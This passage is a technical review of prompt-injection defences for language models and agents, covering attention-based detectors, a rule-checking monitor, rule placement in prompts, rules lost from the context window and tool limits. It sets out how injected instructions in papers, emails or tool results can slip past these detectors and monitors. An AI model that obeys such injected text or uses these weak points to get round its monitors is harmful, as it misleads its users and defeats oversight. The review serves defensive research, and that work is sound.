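The method missed far fewer injections in emails than PIShield, which missed 85%, but its false alarms make it hard to use. At a conference with 100 contaminated papers among 10,000, it would flag 97 of the contaminated papers and 4,257 clean ones, so about one alarm in 45 would be correct.

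Attention Tracker did even worse in tests by Geng and colleagues. It flagged every text, clean or contaminated, in six datasets of long texts, most between 4,000 and 20,000 tokens. They also tried using AttnTrace after each alarm to remove the text most responsible for the model's output. On clean inputs from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several documents, this lowered answer quality from 0.59 to 0.40.

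Length alone could cause these false alarms. By the earlier dilution calculation, a 30-token trusted instruction with a score lead of 5 receives 94% of the weight next to 300 tokens of data but only 27% next to 12,000, even with no injection. A threshold of 50%, chosen on short texts, would flag the clean paper. Hung and colleagues could not have found this problem with the 30 sentences they used to select the heads.

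#### An independent test

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as banking. They treated the user's task as the trusted instruction and the tool's output as the data. Detection was close to chance for most model families. They attribute this to the tools' long, structured outputs, which break the method's assumptions about attention.

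This result is more damaging than a high false positive rate, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. If it is near 0.5, no threshold will separate clean from contaminated inputs well. But Kawasaki and Lee used only 51 AgentDojo samples. Even if half were clean and half contaminated, the margin of error for one model's AUROC would be about 0.16, so they could have missed a weak signal.

They also found that Attention Tracker's public code uses a different formula from the paper. It divides the weight on the instruction by the combined weight on the instruction and the data:

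$$\text{FS}^{l,h} = \frac{A^{l,h}(I)}{A^{l,h}(I)+A^{l,h}(D)}.$$

This matters when a head puts most of its weight on a sink outside both the instruction and the data. If the start marker receives 0.80, the instruction 0.15 and the data 0.05, the paper's formula gives 0.15 and the code gives 0.75. The division removes the sink's effect but not the effect of length. For some models, the code also misplaced the boundaries between instruction and data. Kawasaki and Lee corrected this error, but it may have affected earlier tests that relied on the public code.

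The AttnDA variant replaces the plain average with a weighted sum over all heads. It gives more weight to heads that better separate clean from contaminated training examples, including heads whose attention to the trusted instruction rises under attack. This improved detection on agent benchmarks when the training data came from the same kind of application, but classifiers trained on other data still did poorly on AgentDojo.

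### PISanitizer

PISanitizer deliberately prompts a model to follow any instructions in a text and finds out which tokens it attends to. Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for this, whatever the acting model was. The procedure runs before the acting model receives the text:

1. The model receives the text with a prompt to do whatever the text says, and generates a single token.
2. For each token $k$ of the text, the software averages the attention weights $a_k^{lh}$ from the output token over the $H$ heads of each layer. It keeps the highest of these layer averages, $s_k = \max_l \frac{1}{H}\sum_h a_k^{lh}$.
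3. A filter smooths the scores over nine neighbouring tokens, or five in texts of under 500 tokens.
4. The software looks for peaks in the smoothed scores, ignores those below 0.005, and joins peaks less than ten tokens apart into groups. Peaks at tokens 5,000, 5,007 and 5,015 would form one group, and a peak at 9,200 would form another.
5. It finds the group with the highest unsmoothed score and deletes that group if the score is above 0.01.
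6. It repeats the procedure until it finds nothing more to delete, up to five times.

Taking the maximum over layers is meant to preserve a signal that appears in only a few of them. If a token's average weight is 0.04 in one of 32 layers and 0.001 in the others, the maximum is 0.04, well above the threshold, while the average over all layers is 0.0022. But when Geng and colleagues averaged over all layers instead, injections still succeeded only 1% of the time, while answer quality on HotpotQA fell from 0.59 to 0.55. The maximum thus seems to help mainly by preventing wrong deletions.

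The special prompt is more important. Without it, a plain injected instruction succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 4% with it. Using the user's own question as the prompt cut success to 1%, but answer quality on clean texts fell from 0.59 to 0.42, because the model also attended to the passages it needed to answer, and the software deleted them.

#### Results and adaptive tests

On HotpotQA, an injection that combined several common tricks succeeded 66% of the time without a defence and 1% with PISanitizer. Answer quality on contaminated inputs rose from 0.24 to 0.59, the same as on clean inputs. With PISanitizer, injections succeeded at most 4% of the time across six datasets and six styles of injection. The success rate on HotpotQA was 1 or 2% for texts of up to 4,000 words, 4,000 to 8,000, and more than 8,000. PISanitizer therefore avoided the decline with length that affects many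 detectors. Cleaning a text took about 1.8 seconds.

On average, PISanitizer removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. Clean texts lost less than one token each. It did worse on code, where it removed only 53% of the tokens in a plain injection, and the quality of the completed code was 0.37 instead of 0.42. Even so, the attack succeeded in only 4% of cases, because an instruction missing half its words often no longer works.

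PISanitizer is meant to put an attacker in a dilemma, because an instruction that strongly compels a model should also draw strong attention. Geng and colleagues tested this with six attacks adapted to the method, four written by hand and two that used automated search to lower the attention on the injected tokens. These attacks succeeded in 35 to 82% of HotpotQA cases without a defence and in 0 to 4% with PISanitizer. One of the searches also tried to keep the instruction effective, but the two goals proved hard to reach together.

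This is encouraging, but people who design a defence rarely attack it as hard as others would, and each search stopped after 500 steps. In the main tests, plain injections sometimes got past PISanitizer more often than elaborate ones did, possibly because they drew less attention. The hardest case for this method would be an instruction that draws little attention but that the model still obeys.

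PISanitizer also can't distinguish legitimate instructions from hostile ones. In AgentDojo, for example, a bill may contain payment details that the agent needs. With GPT-4o as the agent, PISanitizer lowered the success rate of attacks from 48% to 3%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 82% to 71%. In 11 of the 13 cases where it affected the task, it had removed a legitimate instruction. It also doesn't protect against false statements that contain no instruction, such as a claim that a malicious software package is the best one.

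### AgentWatcher

AgentWatcher does not delete text on the basis of attention alone. It waits until the acting model has proposed an answer or an action, such as a bank transfer, and looks for the text that led to it. Wang and colleagues give an attribution model the user's task, the untrusted text $C$ and the proposed action, in that order. For each token of the text, they average the attention weights from all tokens of the action over all heads and layers. If $A_i$ is the result for token $i$, a window of $w$ tokens starting at $i$ has the score

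$$S(i)=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}A_{i+k}.$$

The default window has ten tokens. The method takes the highest-scoring window and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, for a total of 210. It repeats the search until it has three such passages that don't overlap. In a 12,000-token paper, the three passages total 630 tokens, or about 5% of the text.

The expansion is necessary because the model may attend to only a few tokens of an injected instruction. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models collect information from a stretch of text in tokens such as full stops. They also call these tokens sinks, but unlike the sinks described earlier, these carry content. Because of the causal mask, a full stop can collect information only from the text before it, which is a reason to keep more text before the window than after it.

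#### Avoiding fixed cuts

The ten-token window can start at any token, so no fixed boundary can divide an instruction. If the window lies inside an instruction of up to 60 tokens, the selected passage contains the whole instruction. For longer instructions, this depends on where the attention peaks. The passage would contain all of LongPIBench's 175-token injection only if the window started between the injection's 116th and 151st tokens. If the window started elsewhere in the injection, the passage would contain only part of it, but at least 60 tokens. Wang and colleagues' tests on long documents don't show how much this matters, because the researchers asked GPT-5 to write injected instructions of ideally under 30 tokens.

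Wang and colleagues compared their sliding windows with a version that averages attention over fixed segments. On government reports, a plain injection succeeded in 18% of cases with fixed segments and 6% with sliding windows. The difference was smaller on most other datasets. They attribute the difference to instructions being split between segments.

#### The rule-based check

A second model, the monitor, receives the selected passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. The rules describe what counts as an injection, such as a request to do something beyond the user's task. For agents, further rules exempt legitimate instructions. For instance, if the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email don't count as injected. The monitor writes a short explanation, gives its verdict and extracts the injected text.

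Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, as the monitor and trained it on 20,000 examples, half of them contaminated. It did almost as well without this training.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to at most 1%, while the share of tasks completed on clean inputs fell from 73% to 71%. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attack success fell from 31% to 2% and performance on clean inputs stayed at 99%. On InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents with tools, attack success fell from 24% to 4% for the basic attack and from 28% to 1% for a stronger one. InjecAgent doesn't measure performance on clean tasks.

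Wang and colleagues also ran tests on six datasets of long texts. The table gives attack success in per cent, first for a plain injection and then for one that combines several tricks. In the "Monitor alone" column, the monitor checked the whole text without selection by attention. The last column compares quality on clean texts without a defence and with AgentWatcher.

| Dataset | No defence | AgentWatcher | Monitor alone | Clean quality |
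|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 32 / 50 | 3 / 2 | 10 / 0 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Government reports | 86 / 89 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| HotpotQA | 13 / 34 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 | 0.58 → 0.57 |
| News summaries | 81 / 87 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Passage retrieval | 11 / 56 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| Questions about papers | 11 / 30 | 4 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 0.32 → 0.32 |

AgentWatcher worked well on every dataset, mostly because of its monitor. Averaged over the six datasets, plain injections succeeded in 3% of cases with the selection step and 6% without it. In AgentDojo, it made no difference to attack success. These results are therefore good evidence for checking text against explicit rules, but only modest evidence for using attention weights to find injections. The selection step may matter more in texts much longer than these.

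Selection also shortens the text the monitor has to reason about. Even so, one check took about eight seconds. Wang and colleagues suggest running AgentWatcher only before risky actions.

In six adaptive tests on code, attacks succeeded 3 to 9% of the time with AgentWatcher and 21 to 60% without it. Four of the attacks were written by hand to persuade the monitor not to raise an alarm. The other two used automated search, guided by the responses of the acting model and the monitor. None was designed specifically to lower attention, so these tests provide little evidence about how well the selection step resists attack.

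### Where position bias enters

Position affects Attention Tracker from the moment its heads are selected, because the contaminated examples used to select them all had the injection at the end, close to the token whose attention weights the method uses. Some of the selected heads may respond well to late injections but poorly to earlier ones. The injections in LongPIBench were probably near the end too, so the low miss rates there don't show how well the method detects injections in the middle.

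In PISanitizer and AgentWatcher, the first token of the input belongs to a prompt or to the user's task, so the strongest attention sink is usually outside the document. But Hsieh and colleagues found that whole passages at the start and end of a series also received extra attention. In AgentWatcher, the proposed action comes directly after the document, which could also bias attention toward the document's end.

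AgentWatcher is the more vulnerable of the two methods because it depends on a ranking. Suppose five windows of a document have the following attention scores, in arbitrary units. The baseline is the score that harmless, irrelevant text would get in the same position.

| Window | Raw score | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Passage the user asked about | 29 | 10 | 19 |
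| Injected instruction in the middle | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Next-to-last paragraph | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Last paragraph | 40 | 37 | 3 |

AgentWatcher would select the text with the highest raw scores, which would be the last paragraph, the opening and the passage the user asked about, so the monitor would never receive the injected instruction. Wang and colleagues found that selecting more windows made AgentWatcher noticeably more robust in AgentDojo, which is consistent with an injection not always ranking first.

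PISanitizer can recover from a bad ranking because it deletes the strongest group and searches again. If a harmless passage scores high, PISanitizer would delete some useful text, but it could still remove the injection in the next round. The method fails if the injection's score is below 0.01 or if five rounds aren't enough. This fixed threshold could become a problem in very long texts. With the score lead of 5 used earlier, a token has a weight of 0.012 among 12,000 tokens, just above the threshold, but only 0.0015 among 100,000.

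#### What random placement can reveal

Geng and colleagues inserted injections at random places and don't break down their results by position. Random placement would still have exposed a large region that PISanitizer left unprotected. Over the six datasets, the combined style succeeded in about 2 of 600 cases with PISanitizer, so the true success rate is probably below 1.2%. Without a defence, the success rate was 74%. If undefended success doesn't depend on position, a completely unprotected region could cover at most about 1.6% of the possible places, or roughly 190 tokens in a 12,000-token paper.

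This makes a general weakness in the middle unlikely for texts of this kind. But the first and last sentences of a paper fit easily into 190 tokens, so the results can't rule out a weakness at the very start or end. A defender would have to test those places separately.

AgentWatcher's results are harder to interpret because its tables report attack success, not how often the selected text contained the injection. If the acting model ignores an injected instruction, the instruction may draw little attention and AgentWatcher may miss it without any harm to the user. The attack success rate would then be low even though AgentWatcher had missed the instruction.

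### Would subtracting a baseline help?

In the example above, subtracting the baseline would move the injected instruction from fifth place to second, and the monitor would receive it. Hsieh and colleagues got a large improvement of this kind when they used attention to find relevant passages in the middle of a text. Neither PISanitizer nor AgentWatcher subtracts a positional baseline, and their published comparisons of ways to combine attention weights don't include this step.

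The correction would probably be easier to add to PISanitizer. Its prompt is always the same, so a defender could measure the average score at each position over many clean texts of similar length, then store the curve and reuse it. The threshold of 0.01 would then need to change. AgentWatcher's baseline also depends on the user's task and the proposed action, so a stored curve would be less accurate. Measuring a new curve for every input would require many extra runs. A simple alternative is to select more windows, although the monitor would then have a longer text to process.

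Attention Tracker needs a correction for length more than it needs one for position. Instead of using a single threshold, a defender could compare each focus score with the scores of clean documents of the same length and type. That might have prevented many false alarms on long papers. It would not help on AgentDojo if the signal there is as weak as Kawasaki and Lee found.

Any such correction may help little with instructions that already attract strong attention. In the tests above, attacks rarely succeeded against either PISanitizer or AgentWatcher, which leaves little room for improvement.

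### Influence by an indirect route

Subtracting a baseline can't recover a signal that the output token's attention never contained. Geng and colleagues argue that a token can't influence the output if it receives no attention. This is true only if no other token attends to it either. Suppose a later full stop gives an injected word a weight of 0.5 in one layer, and the output token gives the full stop a weight of 0.4 in the next. The path calculation used earlier multiplies these weights, so the word has a total weight of 0.2 at the output, although the output token never attended to it directly.

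AgentWatcher keeps the 150 tokens before the window, so it allows for this when the full stop is close to the instruction. If the information travels further through the text, the method would select the wrong passage. The replacement test described earlier could reveal such cases by finding a passage that has a large effect on the output but a low attention score.

### Shared authors and independent evidence

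Jinyuan Jia, Runpeng Geng and Yanting Wang worked on both PISanitizer and AgentWatcher, and Jia is also an author of LongPIBench. The favourable results for the two methods come from their designers, who also produced the figures for competing detectors in the same tests. This is common in the field, but small choices about prompts and thresholds can greatly change a detector's error rates. Attention Tracker's false positive rate, for example, was 23 to 43% in LongPIBench and 100% in the PISanitizer tests, although the two also used different documents.

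Kawasaki and Lee's study, which shares no authors with any of these projects, supports the conclusion that Attention Tracker works poorly outside short texts. It does not test PISanitizer or AgentWatcher. LongPIBench's main comparison of defences also leaves both out, so it does not show how they would handle its longer injections that claim to come from someone in authority.

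## Where should safety instructions be placed?

PISanitizer and AgentWatcher search for the injected instruction. A simpler approach leaves it in the text and relies on the model to follow the trusted instructions instead, so their position in the input may matter. A developer can put them before the untrusted text, after it or at both ends, or repeat them throughout a long session. Trusted instructions can be safety rules, which tell the model to treat the document as data and ignore any requests in it, or task instructions, which describe what the user wants, such as a review of a paper. The best-known defence of this type, the sandwich, repeats the task instruction rather than a safety rule.

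### Developers' advice on answer quality

For inputs of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting long documents near the top of the prompt, above the question, instructions and examples. An earlier edition said that putting the question at the end could improve answers by up to 30% in tests, especially with several complex documents, but the current long-context advice omits this figure. For Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic explained that the model should recall instructions at the end better because they are closer to the answer.

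OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, by contrast, says that instructions both before and after a long context work better than instructions in only one of these places. It advises developers who want to give them only once to put them above the context. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends no fixed order and tells developers to try several. Tabbit's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page of prompt templates from another company, reports that Google's guide for Gemini 3 puts the question after a long context.

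This advice is about answer quality and may not apply to security. Developers who measure answer quality usually have one set of instructions that they want the model to follow. An injection adds a competing set, and a layout that helps the model follow instructions in general could also help it follow the injected ones.

### Rules before the text

Because of the causal mask, a document's tokens can attend to a safety rule only if the rule comes before them. Placing the rule first lets the model take it into account as it processes each sentence. Many applications also put standing rules in the system instructions, which models are trained to prioritize. The disadvantage is that the rule gets further from the answer as the document grows.

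In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested such a rule on short and long versions of the same questions. They started with the SQuAD documents that Chen and colleagues had used for detection and removal. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 1,500 to 2,000 words on the same topic for each side of the sentence containing the answer, without giving the answer away, so the answer is always near the middle. Of 900 samples, 694 passed the checks, and their long contexts averaged 4,032 words, or about 4,900 tokens.

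The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five fixed injection styles. The rule before the text tells the model not to follow instructions in the data. The sandwich defence repeats the user's question after the text.

| Acting model | Context | No defence | Rule before | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Short | 87.2 | 89.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Long | 87.4 | 85.5 | 52.2 |
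| Llama-3.1-70B | Short | 70.5 | 43.1 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Long | 75.5 | 81.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Short | 76.5 | 70.5 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Long | 73.5 | 71.4 | 27.7 |

The rule helped substantially only for Llama-3.1-70B with short contexts, where it cut attack success by 27 points. This benefit disappeared with long contexts. Phan and colleagues conclude that such rules get diluted in longer texts. This explanation fits the Llama-3.1-70B results, but there is little evidence for it in the other two models' results, because the rule hardly affected them at either length.

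Dilution also can't explain why the rule made Llama-3.1-70B more vulnerable in long contexts. At worst, dilution should make the rule useless, so that attacks succeed as often as they do without it. But plain injections succeeded 55% of the time with the rule and 38% without it, a difference far too large to be chance with 694 contexts. Developers who add a rule should therefore test whether it helps at the context lengths their application will handle.

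### Instructions after the text and at both ends

An instruction placed after the document stays next to the answer however long the document is, so recency bias should favour it. But the causal mask prevents the document's tokens from attending to anything that comes later, so the model processes the document without the instruction. Putting the instruction at both ends should let the document's tokens attend to the first copy while keeping the second close to the answer. "Lost in the Middle" (2023) found that placing the query at both ends helped greatly with key-value retrieval but little with question answering.

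The results in the table are consistent with the argument from recency. Repeating the question lowered attack success by 26 to 50 points, and the protection was slightly better in long contexts than in short ones. The undefended prompt already had the question before the text, so the comparison measures what a second copy adds, not how well an instruction would work if it came only after the text.

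Even so, between a quarter and a half of the attacks in long contexts succeeded against the sandwich. Its effect depended heavily on the style of injection. For Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced the success rate from 38% to 4% for plain injections, but only from 98% to 69% for an injection that changed the subject gradually.

#### The sandwich on LongPIBench

Liu and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same defence. With the sandwich, attack success on their four tasks was between 0.92 and 1.00, compared with 0.94 to 1.00 without a defence. The undefended rates raise a question about which model they tested. The text names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the rates match those that the main results give for Qwen3-8B:

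| Task | No defence | Sandwich | Qwen3-8B in the main results | Llama-3.1-8B in the main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Résumé screening | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Email summary | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Code review | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The comparison may mix results from two models. Without an injection, the undefended rates match Llama's, but the sandwich results look more like Qwen's. With the sandwich, the model approved 28% of clean code changes, close to Qwen3-8B's usual 26% and well above Llama's 13%.

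The sandwich results are unfavourable whichever of the two models produced them. If it was Qwen3-8B, the small decreases are within the margin of error. If it was Llama, attack success on emails rose from 0.70 to 0.95.

The difference between the two studies probably comes more from the kind of injection than from length. Liu and colleagues also report results on three earlier benchmarks with short texts, and the sandwich barely helped there either. Attack success fell from 0.67 to 0.61 on one, rose from 0.61 to 0.62 on InjecAgent, and stayed at 0.28 on AgentDojo.

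In the tests by Phan and colleagues, the user asks a factual question and the injected instruction is for an unrelated task, so repeating the question indicates which task the model should do. In LongPIBench, the injected instruction is meant to change the outcome of the user's own task. For example, a model asked to review a paper can do so and still give it the attacker's rating, so repeating the request doesn't contradict the injection. Repeating a safety rule or the grading criteria might work better, but neither study tested putting either one after the document.

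This can't be the whole explanation, because the studies' results also differ on InjecAgent, where the injected action is separate from the user's task. Phan and colleagues found that the sandwich reduced attack success there from 97% to 12% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 99% to 34% for Qwen3-30B. They used larger models and different injections. They also counted only runs in which the agent produced a well-formed action, and the share of such runs fell from about 99% to 78% with the sandwich. Repeating the task seems to have disrupted some agents as well as protecting others.

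### Reminders through a long session

An agent may read hundreds of tool results after receiving its instructions. If each result has 2,000 tokens, a rule at the start is 100,000 tokens away after 50 steps. When the context window is nearly full, the rule may also lose the advantage it usually gets from being at the start. A reminder after every result would keep a copy of the rule within about 2,000 tokens of the agent's next decision.

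Repetition also counteracts dilution. In the earlier calculation, a 30-token passage with a score lead of 5 received 4.3% of the attention among 100,000 tokens. If each copy had the same lead, 50 copies of a 30-token rule would together receive 69% of the attention while taking up only 1.5% of the tokens, although attention is not the same as influence.

Developers already use reminders to improve performance. For very long conversations, Anthropic recommends inserting them into the user's turn. Its guide also recommends repeating one instruction to Claude Fable 5.1 after each round of tool results, as a system message that applies only to that turn. This is meant to save time by making the agent run independent tool calls together. Anthropic reports no figures on whether repeated safety rules reduce injections.

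The word "reminder" can confuse developers who compare results. OpenAI reports that three system-prompt "reminders", which tell the agent to keep working, use its tools and plan ahead, raised GPT-4.1's score on a coding benchmark by close to 20%. But these reminders appear only once, at the start. Phan and colleagues' "Reminder" also appears only once, as a single rule before the text, so neither result measures the effect of repeating a rule during a session.

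The closest evidence on repeated reminders comes from the sandwich defense, which reminds the model of its task once. Its mixed results suggest that repeated reminders could help against some injections, but an operator would need to check that they don't disrupt the agent's work. Reminders should also reach the model through a channel that documents and tool results can't write to, because otherwise an attacker could disguise an injected instruction as a reminder.

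### Selecting and reordering the text

Phan and colleagues developed MINE, a defence that changes the document instead of the instructions. It keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question and puts the most relevant one first. An injected instruction about an unrelated subject should be dropped as irrelevant, without MINE having to recognise it as an injection.

MINE first divides the text into sentences and joins short ones until each passage has at least 50 characters. An embedding model turns the question and every passage into vectors of length 1. All passages start with equal weights, which add up to 1. In 20 small steps, the method adjusts the weights to increase

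$$-\tfrac12\log\left(1-\text{sim}(e_q,e_C)^2\right)-\alpha\sum_i w_i\lVert e_i-e_C\rVert^2.$$

Here $e_q$ is the question's vector, $e_i$ is the vector of passage $i$, and $w_i$ is that passage's weight. The vector $e_C$ is the weighted average of the passage vectors, rescaled to length 1, and $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity.

The first term rewards relevance. It is 0.51 if the selection's similarity to the question is 0.8, and 0.05 if the similarity is 0.3. The second term penalises passages that differ from the rest of the selection. A passage with a similarity of 0.9 to the weighted average has a squared distance of 0.2 from it, while one with a similarity of 0.2 has a squared distance of 1.6. Phan and colleagues set $\alpha$, the strength of the penalty, to 0.4.

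Adding the penalty reduced average attack success against Llama-3.2-3B on short texts from 12.0% to 0.5% and raised accuracy from 79.5% to 84.3%. Apparently, an injected passage can be similar enough to the question to pass a simple relevance test but still stand out from the passages that contain the evidence.

After the last step, MINE keeps the five highest-weighted passages from a short text and the top 40 from a long one. If sentences average 20 words, a 4,032-word context has about 200 of them, so MINE keeps roughly one in five. The acting model receives the question, the selected passages in order of weight, and then an instruction to answer only from this evidence.

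#### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

In long contexts with MINE, the five fixed styles of injection succeeded at most 3.31% of the time with any of the three acting models. Their average success rate was 0.4 to 1.6%, compared with 25 to 52% with the sandwich and 71 to 85% with the rule before the text. MINE also did little harm when no injection was present. On clean short texts, Llama-3.1-70B answered 92.2% of questions correctly with MINE and 92.5% without it.

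Phan and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings and used injected text that resembled the document's topic. The results for Llama-3.1-70B, in per cent, were as follows:

| Defence | Attack success, short | Attack success, long | Correct answers, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 98.9 | 2.9 |
| Rule before | 61.1 | 98.3 | 2.7 |
| Sandwich | 16.3 | 39.8 | 58.5 |
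| MINE | 4.8 | 23.2 | 65.1 |

For this model in long contexts, attack success against MINE rose from an average of 0.4% to 23.2%. MINE still did better than the other two defences, even though the attack was designed specifically to defeat it. An attacker who adapted to the sandwich might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

#### Does the order of the passages matter?

Phan and colleagues put the most relevant passage first because models often overlook content in the middle, and they say this improves accuracy. However, they didn't test the ordering separately, and their method also removes most of the text and adds an instruction at the end. Either of these other changes could account for much of the benefit.

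Their agent tests suggest that reordering passages isn't needed for security. When MINE filters tool results, it keeps the passages in their original order, because rearranged structured data would be hard to interpret. Attacks on InjecAgent still succeeded only 0.1% of the time with Qwen3-30B and 2.1% with Llama-3.1-70B. This test was relatively easy for a filter, since an injection in a short tool result stands out from the other fields. A simpler clustering method did slightly better.

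Reordering could even help an attacker. MINE's weights don't depend on where a passage was in the document, so moving an injected passage doesn't affect whether it gets through. But if the passage gets through with a high weight, MINE puts it near the top of the evidence.

MINE suits narrow questions best. In Phan and colleagues' long contexts, one sentence contains the answer, so discarding 80% of the text does little harm. A reviewer needs nearly the whole paper, and an injected sentence praising the paper could look relevant to a request for its strengths. MINE's low attack rates therefore don't show that it would protect LongPIBench's paper-review task. MINE's sentence splitter also works poorly on code and tables.

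### Rules that disappear from the context window

A rule has no effect if it is no longer in the model's input. Losing a rule this way is similar to a detector truncating a document before the injected instruction, except that the missing text is trusted.

Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens, the system instructions take up 2,000, and each exchange with the agent adds 4,000. The window can hold the system instructions and 49 exchanges. In the first exchange, the user tells the agent to ask before deleting anything. If the application drops the oldest exchange to make room for the 50th, it removes the user's rule but keeps the developer's rules in the system instructions. The application may not notify the user or the agent.

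Compaction carries a different risk. A 4,000-token summary of those 49 exchanges is about 2% of their length, so it must leave out most details. It may record which files the agent has edited but omit the rule about deletion, or it could turn a firm rule into a vague preference. It could also include a request from a document the agent has read without identifying the source, so the agent later treats the request as part of its task.

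Rules can also disappear long before the window is full. OpenAI's API has a separate field for instructions, which apply only to the current request. They don't carry over when a developer continues a conversation by referring to the previous response, so safety rules sent in this field only with the first request are missing from all later ones.

#### Keeping rules in place

The most reliable method is to store the rules outside the conversation and have the application add them to every request. Ordinary code can then check that the exact wording is present before each call to the model. The application also has to recognise any rule that a user gives during the conversation and copy it to the fixed part of the input.

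For long-running agents, Anthropic's guide suggests restoring important information during compaction or giving the agent a tool to fetch it. The guide also describes an alternative to compaction, where the agent starts again with an empty context window and reads its progress from files. One of the sample progress files lists completed work and includes a rule against removing tests. The agent reads this file at the start of the next session, so the rule carries over.

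A safety rule is poorly protected in a file that the agent can edit. An injected instruction could make the agent change the rule, and the change would affect every later session. The agent should be able to read the file that holds the rule but not write to it, and it can keep its progress notes elsewhere.

### Limits on what an agent may do

Even in the best position, a safety rule only makes a model less likely to follow an injection. Suppose an agent with a payment tool attempts an injected payment in 75% of contaminated inputs without a defence and in 25% with a sandwich defence. If the agent has no tool that can move money, none of these inputs can lead to a payment, wherever the injected text is and however long the document is. The software that carries out the agent's actions sets this limit, and text in the context window can't change it.

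Anthropic makes this distinction in its guide for agents that handle money. It offers rules for the system prompt, including one against sending payments, but warns that the text "doesn't enforce anything". If an agent must never pay, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that can only request or queue a payment for a person to release. If the agent is meant to make payments, a person should approve each call to the payment tool.

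Rules and limits can also conflict. Anthropic's recommended text forbids the agent to start a payment even if a person has approved it. If the only payment tool waits for a person's approval, the agent has to call that tool before the person can see the request, but the rule forbids that call. The guide therefore recommends adding a separate tool for requests or removing the sentences that forbid payments.

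Approval works only if the person knows what the agent is about to do. An agent influenced by an injected instruction could describe a payment misleadingly, so the approval screen should show the recipient and amount directly from the tool call rather than the agent's summary.

More elaborate systems enforce a written policy on which actions an agent can take. Liu and colleagues cite several but leave them out of their comparison of defences. Such limits would fit some of LongPIBench's tasks better than others. A code-review agent could write comments without permission to approve changes, and an email program could remove links to sites that aren't on a trusted list.

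Peer review is harder to protect this way because the harmful action is also the one the user requested. No permission setting can distinguish a high rating that the paper deserves from one caused by its author's injected instruction. A conference can limit the damage by leaving the final rating to a person, but a biased list of strengths and weaknesses may still influence that person. The acting model's resistance and the detector's accuracy therefore matter most in tasks where the output is a judgement.
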